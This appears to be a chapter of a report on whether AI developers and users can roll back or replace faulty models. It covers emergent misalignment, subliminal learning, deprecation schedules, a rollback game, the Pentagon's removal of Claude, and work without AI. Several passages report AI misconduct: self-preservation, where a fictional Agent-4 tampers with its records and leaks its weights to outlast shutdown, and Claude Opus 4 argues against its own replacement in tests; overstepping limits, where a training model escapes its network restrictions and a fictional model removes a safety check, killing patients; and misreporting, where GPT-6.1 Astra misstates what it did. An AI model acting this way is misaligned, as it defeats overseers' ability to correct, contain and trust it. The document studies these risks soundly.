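Even a sound checkpoint will develop the fault if the developer repeats the training that caused it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by penalising the internal patterns linked to misalignment while a model trained on bad examples. The penalty worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports more success from removing the relevant patterns altogether, which kept the fault from returning on the second pass. Replacing the bad examples is still simpler, if the developer can identify them.

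OpenAI had trouble tracing the source of a quirk that was harmless in itself. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins so often. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The company looked into it but saw no cause for alarm. When the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4, the company found that a "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

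The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had reused some of the models' answers as examples for later training, so a phrase that earned rewards became more common in the answers, then in the training data, and then in the next model's answers. In March 2026 the company withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which talked about goblins even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, telling the model to stop.

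OpenAI had complete control of its models' weights, data and rewards, but it needed months to find the cause of their habit of mentioning goblins, which anyone could detect by searching for the word. The habit still got into the next model. Restarting from a checkpoint before GPT-5.1 would have helped only if OpenAI had also found the reward signal behind the habit. The delay did little damage because mentioning goblins is harmless. A bias against certain patients could spread in the same way, and it would be harder to detect because there would be no single word to search for.

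Filtering depends on seeing the trait in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines the experiment, in which researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. When they ask the student about animals, it may now prefer cats too. In a version in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the researchers filtered out any visible reference to the trait and used 10,000 samples.

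The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one explanation, which is that the trait shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction and so slightly changes everything the teacher produces, including numbers. A student that learns to match those changes acquires a similar shift.

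The effect goes beyond pets. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Cloud and colleagues' finding that misalignment can spread from model to model in this way, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones. It is less clear how often this happens in commercial training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that students inherit the trait only sometimes, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to a model's weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA is responsible there.

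This matters most to a supplier who goes back to an old checkpoint and wants to catch up quickly. Training February's scheduler on March's schedules to give it March's newer skills could also pass on the fault, even if the supplier first deletes any schedules that treat patients unfairly. The two versions share a base, and hidden transmission is most consistent between models that do. Schedules written by planners, or by a model with a different base, would be safer. If the supplier has only March's schedules, it can look for the trait in the weights as well as in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to use only the change in a student model's weights to identify what it has picked up.

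## Whether an older version can still compete

Suppose February's version of the scheduler never had the fault, and the supplier wants to put that version back into service while repairing the current one. The supplier can do this only if it still has everything the February version needs to run. Even then, the hospital may have a worse scheduler than other hospitals, whose suppliers have kept improving theirs.

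### How long old versions last

Customers can usually get a model for one to two years after its release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and promises not to retire it before 28 May 2027. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Claude Haiku 3, released in March 2024, lasted 25 months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, lasted exactly 12 months, counting from the dates in their full names.

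OpenAI has kept some models a little longer. The 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. OpenAI gave six months' notice for it, as its policy promises, but three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

A company that resells a model can drop it before the developer retires it. GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, on 1 September 2026, three months before Anthropic's retirement date for the model.

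These schedules leave plenty of time to roll back to a version from a few months ago. But if a fault began in an early version and nobody noticed for two years, the last sound version may already be out of service.

Developers retire models because running them is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to their number. A model with few users still needs chips to hold its weights, and the developer wants those chips for newer models.

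Storing the weights is much cheaper. In the same statement, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any future model it uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying users of its chatbot can still choose the model, and developers can apply for access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic picked Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for other models.

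Customers of a retired model can expect its file to survive, but they can't count on anyone running it for them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A hospital would have to negotiate this with OpenAI's sales team, probably in a hurry.

Keeping every model also has a drawback if one turns out to be dangerous. *On model weight preservation*, a commentary by Haggstrom, considers a case in which Anthropic must shut down such a model quickly. Keeping its weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should break its promise to preserve weights in that case, and should not have made it. One reader suggested keeping such weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep smallpox. That would protect them fairly well and would not hinder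 any rollback people wanted, since nobody would want to restore that version.

### What has to come back with the weights

The supplier also needs February's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The weights only work with the numbering used in training, so developers usually store the weights and tokenizer together.

Other dependencies are easier to overlook. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that many components of an AI system work only with one particular version of another component, and that nothing records which one. A fine-tuned add-on needs the exact base model it was made for. Prompts rely on details of the model's behavior, such as how it lays out a table, and filters rely on how it phrases a refusal.

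A search index is a less obvious example. Suppose the scheduler finds relevant patient notes by turning each note and each search into a list of numbers and looking for similar lists. In March the supplier switched to a better method of producing these lists and converted all the notes. If it restores February's method for searches but keeps March's index, the lists no longer match. The scheduler then gets irrelevant notes but no error message, because the search still returns something. The scheduler's memory files and its connections to other software can cause similar problems if their formats have changed since February.

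Developers also withdraw features that older systems relied on. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a service that stored customers' prompts, and told customers to move the prompts into their own software. In October, Anthropic removed temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, from the newest version of its programming interface. A hospital that had tuned its old scheduler with this setting would have to use an older interface or retune the scheduler without it.

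Programmers of ordinary software avoid most of these problems with a lockfile, a list of the exact version of every component. Cesarano and Monperrus want something similar for AI systems. They say a customer could restore its own prompts and filters from such a list, but couldn't make a supplier keep running the model listed there. The customer would also need a contract and a technical way to prove that the supplier was running the agreed version.

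None of this is a serious obstacle to a developer that rolls back its own product after a few days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Rolling back gets harder with time, as more of the surrounding parts change.

### How far behind the fallback version is

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Assume that the best score rises by 15 points a year, which is close to the recent pace. The gap between the fallback version and the frontier is then:

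gap = 15 × (age of the fallback version + length of the repair), with both times in years

A six-month-old fallback version starts 7.5 points behind. If the repair takes three months, the gap grows to 11.25 points because other developers keep improving their models.

If the best downloadable models are about four months behind the frontier, they are 5 points behind. The fallback version is therefore already weaker than the best downloadable models on the day it returns to service, and more than 6 points weaker by the end of the repair. Customers who are unhappy with it could switch to one of those models.

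The gap looks larger when measured by task length. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every four months, a six-month-old model can handle tasks about 35% as long as the best model can, and a nine-month-old model about 21%.

Both calculations assume steady progress, and neither is very informative about a particular job. Comparisons between successive versions are more useful for that. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model scores 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On a test of everyday tasks, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol beats GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost. These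 figures come from the company selling the models. But if they are even roughly right, a hospital that went back to GPT-6 Astra could pay three times as much for slightly worse work, and the extra cost may be a bigger problem than the lost ability.

The age of the fallback version affects these calculations more than anything except the pace of progress. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the gap between the two versions was close to zero.

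### Two developers with suspect models

A supplier might accept a gap of 11 points if its competitors had to accept the same. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each found signs of a serious fault in their best model. Each can keep the model in service or roll it back. A developer that rolls back alone loses business worth 4 to the other. Each suspect model left in service also gives each developer an expected loss of 3, because a disaster caused by either model would bring distrust and new restrictions on both developers. The results below leave out the sales that both would lose if both offered older models.

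| | B keeps its model | B rolls back |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its model** | A −6, B −6 | A +1, B −7 |
| **A rolls back** | A −7, B +1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B keeps its model, A gets −6 by keeping its own and −7 by rolling back. If B rolls back, A gets +1 by keeping and 0 by rolling back. A therefore does better by keeping its model whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both keep their models and each get −6, although each would get 0 if both rolled back.

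More generally, each developer prefers to keep its model when the business it would lose by rolling back, g, exceeds the harm it expects to suffer from its own model, e. That expected harm depends on how likely the developer thinks a disaster is. A 10% chance of a disaster that would do it 30 units of harm gives the 3 in the table. At 5%, e is 1.5. The developer rolls back at 15%, because e is then 4.5. Since the evidence about a suspected fault is often weak, a developer that wants to keep its model can usually find a reason to believe the lower probability.

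A big lead makes g smaller. If A's fallback version is still better than B's best model, few customers will leave, and A might lose 1 instead of 4. A would then roll back for its own safety, even if B did not.

A developer also has more reason to roll back if customers can see the fault, because they may leave if it does nothing. Suppose losing them would cost the developer 2. Keeping the model then costs 3 + 2 = 5, more than the 4 for rolling back, so the developer rolls back. GPT-4o's flattery was highly visible and OpenAI had a recent version to return to, so the decision was easy. The decision would be hardest if the fault were hidden and the fallback version were old.

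The developers could also agree to roll back together. A promise alone doesn't help much, because each developer still gains 1 by breaking it if the other keeps it, but a penalty can help. If an auditor has a 50% chance of catching a developer that breaks the agreement, and the penalty is 3, the expected penalty is 1.5. This raises the expected loss from keeping the model to 4.5, so both roll back. But the auditor has to be able to tell that the model is faulty, and a hidden fault is hard for auditors to find too.

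The same companies face each other every few months, but the table covers only one decision. When decisions repeat, a company that breaks an agreement can expect the others to do the same next time. That makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single decision, unless one decision is important enough to settle the race.

### Shutting down the best model in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines a race in which an American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In one of the two endings, the "slowdown", OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, has aims that conflict with the company's, and shuts it down.

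Whether OpenBrain can still compete after this depends on its lead. The table below shows its position relative to its closest rival, in months. It uses the earlier figures, with a six-month-old fallback version and a three-month repair during which OpenBrain makes no other progress.

| Lead at the start | Fallback version on the first day | Fallback version after three months | Repaired model after three months |
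|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 ahead | level | 6 ahead |
| 3 months | 3 behind | 6 behind | level |
| 1 month | 5 behind | 8 behind | 2 behind |

OpenBrain can roll back and repair its model without ever falling behind if it has a nine-month lead. If its lead is one month, it falls behind immediately and stays behind even if the repair succeeds.

AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a closer race, in which OpenBrain's two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind as 2027 begins. While updating software for a hospital network's medication dispensers, NeuroMorph's model removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. The company immediately takes the model off the market and trains a new version. The new version seems better, but the researchers can't rule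 out that its faults have only become harder to see. NeuroMorph starts using it internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. As the two-developer game would predict, the company withdraws a model quickly when the fault is public but keeps using one when the fault is only suspected.

A close rival makes a rollback more damaging to the developer but less damaging to the country, which can use the rival's model instead. After someone leaks evidence against Agent-4, the President has OpenBrain's and Elaris's models test each other. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but they suggest that Agent-4 is more likely to be the dangerous one. The President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The United States can still fall back on Elaris's model, although it is weaker than Agent-4. No other country except China has a workable alternative, so the rest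 would lose more by doing without Agent-4.

But in this scenario Agent-4 has prepared for its removal. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, and later sends out more copies of itself and offers its services to dozens of governments. OpenBrain has switched off its own copies, but the model is still running elsewhere and China has taken the lead.

Both scenarios are fiction, and the later one can't show what a shorter lead does by itself because it also assumes that Agent-4 resists, that keeping AI systems aligned is slightly easier and that the government responds more competently. Of these assumptions, Agent-4's resistance weakens the case for rollback most, and tests provide some evidence for it. Anthropic reports that in fictional scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, mostly by ethical means, and behaved in worrying ways when the test left it no other option.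 A model's reaction to an invented situation is very different from an actual escape, but it is a reason for developers to take care over how they announce and carry out a rollback.

### What developers did in 2026

The two largest American AI start-ups have faced smaller versions of this choice and have accepted delays several times. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it improved its monitoring and tested its defences. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

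The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a model that was supposed to train offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

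OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to escape from restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found more weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

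On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the incident. In tests, it sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. But it also gave up less easily when a task became difficult, an improvement OpenAI lost by cancelling the release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the trade-off between avoiding this kind of "laziness" and staying within the limits of a task.

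OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came just days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers.

On 30 November Anthropic also announced a delay. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had removed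 a pledge to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. The delay suggests that a developer may slow down without such a pledge, but Anthropic remains free to decide when and for how long.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, that competition makes any delay impossible. OpenAI says that its September pause set it back against competitors, and it paused anyway. But the setback was small compared with the 11.25 index points lost in the earlier rollback example. At 15 points a year, a delay of 11 days loses less than half a point and one of six weeks loses about 1.7 points, even if all progress stops.

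Holding back a new model is also easier than withdrawing one that people already use. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra was already available. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, but OpenAI did not go back to Sol. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June because the government ordered it to. The events of 2026 therefore show that developers will delay a model over a suspected fault, but not whether they would voluntarily return to models from six months earlier.

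Both companies want rules that would also apply to their competitors. On 30 November, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. In the game, common standards would reduce g. Amodei argued that only a law could secure wide compliance, and proposed letting a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous.

Existing agreements are weaker. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that signatories of a White House accord on AI agreed on 3 December on dates for some of its measures. They are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place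 by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make hidden faults more visible, but none of the measures CNA lists would oblige a company to roll back a faulty model or penalise it for keeping one.

### Which tasks need the newest model

The optimists' best reply is that most users aren't competing. If the February version of a hospital's scheduling model filled the operating theatres well enough in February, it can probably still do so in August, because another company's release of a better model doesn't make patients harder to schedule. The hospital may miss the newer version's improvements, and will have to adjust if it has already come to rely on them, but an 11-point gap on the index might make no difference to its waiting lists.

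OpenAI's recommendations fit this view. The company suggests that customers who still use GPT-4o, once its leading model, switch to GPT-6 Luna, which free users of ChatGPT were getting in October 2026. Someone whose work has needed only GPT-4o has no obvious need for a frontier model.

The same schedule makes a different recommendation for security work, which is to replace a retiring cybersecurity model with "the most capable cyber model available to you". Defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do, so they need better models whenever attackers get them. While OpenAI was testing its own defences, its agents found a way to exploit Brotli, a widely used data compression program. An attacker with a similar model could have found it too. If a bank's security team had to go back to a nine-month-old model, and the best downloadable models were four months behind the frontier, any criminal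 with enough computing power could have a better model than the bank. Going back would make the bank safer only if the newest model had a quite serious fault.

AI research also needs the newest models, because developers use them to build the next ones. A rollback therefore slows future progress. *AI 2027* gives illustrative numbers for a fictional developer, OpenBrain, whose Agent-1 eventually doubles the speed at which it improves its algorithms and whose Agent-2 triples it. If OpenBrain had to use Agent-1 instead of Agent-2 for three months, it would make six months of progress at the normal human rate instead of nine. This loss would add to the gap in ability between the two models.

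Anthropic is now trying a mild form of this restriction. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though its researchers can still use older models. Anthropic gives up much less this way than it would in a six-month rollback, but the restriction applies to the kind of work where using an older model puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage.

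## What it has taken to switch systems or do without

An organisation that can't get a sound version from its current supplier has to switch to another supplier or do the work without AI. The US Department of Defense faced this choice in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its networks. The removal took just over seven months and is probably the largest test of replacement so far.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

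In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there. Staff used it mainly to summarise large quantities of raw information. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, it worked much like a chatbot on top of existing software and couldn't set off a weapon. Some of this work went through Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and helps analysts identify targets.

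Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says he recognised the danger of depending on one AI provider in January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic calls the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the model refused a task or stopped working during the next operation, and he raised this with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as saying the department's leaders then realised they were potentially "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

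The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Talks collapsed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland) reports that Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its military work to another provider. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, so the Pentagon had to replace Claude while using it in a war.

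No other remedy would have given the Pentagon what it wanted. It couldn't retrain Claude, because Anthropic holds the weights, and an older version would have come with the same conditions. Anthropic's control over the model also counted against the company in court. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that restricted models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, but the judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*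 (2026) explains. A developer's power to alter a model, which optimists regard as a safeguard, is one only for customers who trust the developer.

### Seven months to remove Claude

In March, Michael said he was "pretty confident" of meeting the deadline because the leading models were proving largely interchangeable. Staff used them in much the same way, he said, "so the disruption is, we think, minimal", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. The Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models by then. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, was more cautious, saying it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the tools being used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

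Michael was right about the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take one model out and install another. Replacing what people had built around Claude was slower. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks), and would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers who moved to another system would lose the agents they had made to search large collections of data. Each new system also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who heads a company that supplies software security to the government, estimated that recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

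Many of the people who had to make the switch didn't want to. Staff and contractors told Reuters, in a report carried by Military Times, that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said colleagues were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. Some had gone back to searching data by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Others were deliberately slow, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

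Waiting can make sense for an individual team. If moving takes ten weeks of work and a settlement has a 50% chance, a team that waits saves five weeks on average. But if every team waits and no settlement comes, the whole department misses the deadline. Contractors had a similar choice. They could move quickly to another supplier, or unwind Anthropic's tools in a way that would let them return if the Pentagon reversed its decision.

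Some parts of the military moved sooner. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Meanwhile the Pentagon signed agreements that opened its classified networks to eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. One of the eight, Reflection AI, had not yet released a model (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*). On 31 August the department announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

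By then Hegseth's deadline had passed. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, that everything in Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

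On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked because several people had said in interviews that Claude was still in wide use, and that the department had used it as recently as the previous week for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also described Claude as part of Maven, but gave no date for that use in the BBC report reproduced in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Michael was wrong if they meant that Maven still contained Claude in late September, but he and the BBC's sources may both be right if the Maven work had already moved off Claude and analysts were using it elsewhere.

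MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department gave the same statement to a second outlet. But when a television interviewer later asked Michael, on 20 November, whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and not for supply-chain work, which leaves open whether Claude is still in use for something else. His answer is reported in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that is a weaker source than the others.

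### One AI system replaced by several

The statement of 5 October came 220 days after the order of 27 February, about five weeks later than Hegseth had allowed. This was slower than Michael forecast but much faster than Saunders's estimate for recertifying a single system. The department may have sped up its approvals, or contractors who earn money from a slow process may overestimate how long it needs to take. Competition also helped, because OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, so the Pentagon never had to look for a willing replacement.

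Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that AI systems are "not just plug and play". She had also warned of a problem that is hard to measure. People who have used a model for months learn which of its answers to double-check, and after a switch they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. A hospital that changed its scheduler would have the same problem, and its staff would be least alert to the new system's faults in the first few weeks, when those faults would be easiest to undo.

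It is unclear whether the new systems are worse. Michael says that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and find Grok much faster, but he had staked his reputation on the change. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That comparison is weak evidence about the models, because the official blamed the government's set-up, which didn't allow staff to build agents or connect the AI to their email.

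The Pentagon could also keep using Claude throughout the switch, an advantage that a user with a dangerous system would lack. Staff could move one task at a time and return to the old tool whenever the new one failed. In the earlier example, the hospital scheduler's fault does £3 million of harm a year, so it would do another £1.75 million during a careful seven-month migration. If the fault were so bad that the hospital had to stop using the scheduler on the first day, it would need some other way of working for those seven months.

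Dependence on AI in general seems to have grown while dependence on Claude ended. One official told Vincent in September that he had forbidden his team to bring him any work they hadn't put through AI at least once, because he wanted to force them to learn. The return to Excel shows that some people could still do some tasks by hand, but the official who described it called the shift wasteful.

The new suppliers could also bring back the old dispute. Several have said that the military won't use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its agreement after a public outcry. Having several suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop any one, but it helps less if they all refuse the same thing.

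Outside the military, the government reversed course. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic against the wider restrictions. On 27 October the company announced a discount for federal, state and local bodies and claimed that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twenty-fold in a year, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Agencies that delayed after February's order would therefore have avoided switching away and back. The Pentagon may not follow the civilian agencies. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, and 17 former national security officials have supported it, arguing in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that the department announced its conclusion first and found reasons later. But Michael has ruled out a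 return, Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

### Losing a familiar model

Ordinary users can also make it difficult to withdraw a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many people objected strongly. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

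This reversal was technically easy because OpenAI still had the weights and was still running the model for developers. But the pressure came from people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, the model whose flattery OpenAI had rolled back in April. Some of them probably missed the warmth that critics saw as a milder form of that flattery. A developer that tries to correct such a tendency may face objections from the users it is trying to protect.

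OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT went better for the company. In January 2026 it announced that the model would be removed on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since the first attempt, OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and added more settings for tone. Users protested again, but OpenAI didn't give way. Developers who build on GPT-4o directly have until January 2027. In the six months between the two attempts, most users had switched on their own and OpenAI had learned what the rest would miss, but a developer that needs to remove a dangerous fault can't wait that long.

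A US government order took Claude Fable 5 out of service without notice on 12 June 2026, for about 18 days. Customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, from the same supplier, by changing the model name in their software. Opus 4.8 had come out on 28 May and Fable 5 after that, so customers had used Fable 5 for at most two weeks and few can have built much on it. If the government had switched off a model that hospitals had used for a year, along with the older models that shared its weaknesses, 18 days would have been a long time for the hospitals to do without them.

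Suppliers may also drop a customer for commercial reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a plan to cut off access to its models for Cursor, a popular programming tool, after SpaceX bought the company that makes it. The proposed date was 12 November, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks. Cursor already offered models from several developers, so the plan threatened its users' choice of models more than the tool itself. The maker of a product built only on OpenAI's models would have had to find and test a replacement in that time, which was less than half of what the Pentagon first allowed itself.

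### Measuring work without AI

All these users could switch to another AI system. Evidence about people without that option is scarcer, and much of it comes from interruptions that lasted hours or weeks.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days after the ban, the Italians' output fell by about half relative to the others', then recovered.

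The recovery within a week may partly reflect programmers regaining access to ChatGPT rather than adapting to its loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Italians' use of tools for getting round internet blocks. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, so Italian programmers had all learned their trade without it. That will be less true of each new group of recruits.

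Researchers have also studied ChatGPT's outages, which are useful because nobody chooses when they happen. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just published news. This is good evidence that some investors were using it to interpret the news, but poor evidence about dependence, because an outage of a few hours can make doing without ChatGPT look easier or harder than it would be over a longer period. It can look easier because people who know the service will soon return put off difficult tasks until then, and harder because people who would find another method within a fortnight haven't yet had time to look for it.

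A study of Polish hospitals comes closer to the case of the retired planners. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at doctors who had begun using an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the hospitals introduced the system, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or different patients, could explain part of the fall. But if the AI caused most of it, skilled people became noticeably worse at working alone within months, and a hospital that switched such a system off would get worse results than it had before buying it.

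METR had a different problem when it tried to measure how much AI helps programmers. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. AI made them 19% slower, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it had trouble keeping the comparison fair. In February 2026 it reported that 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, even though METR paid by the hour.

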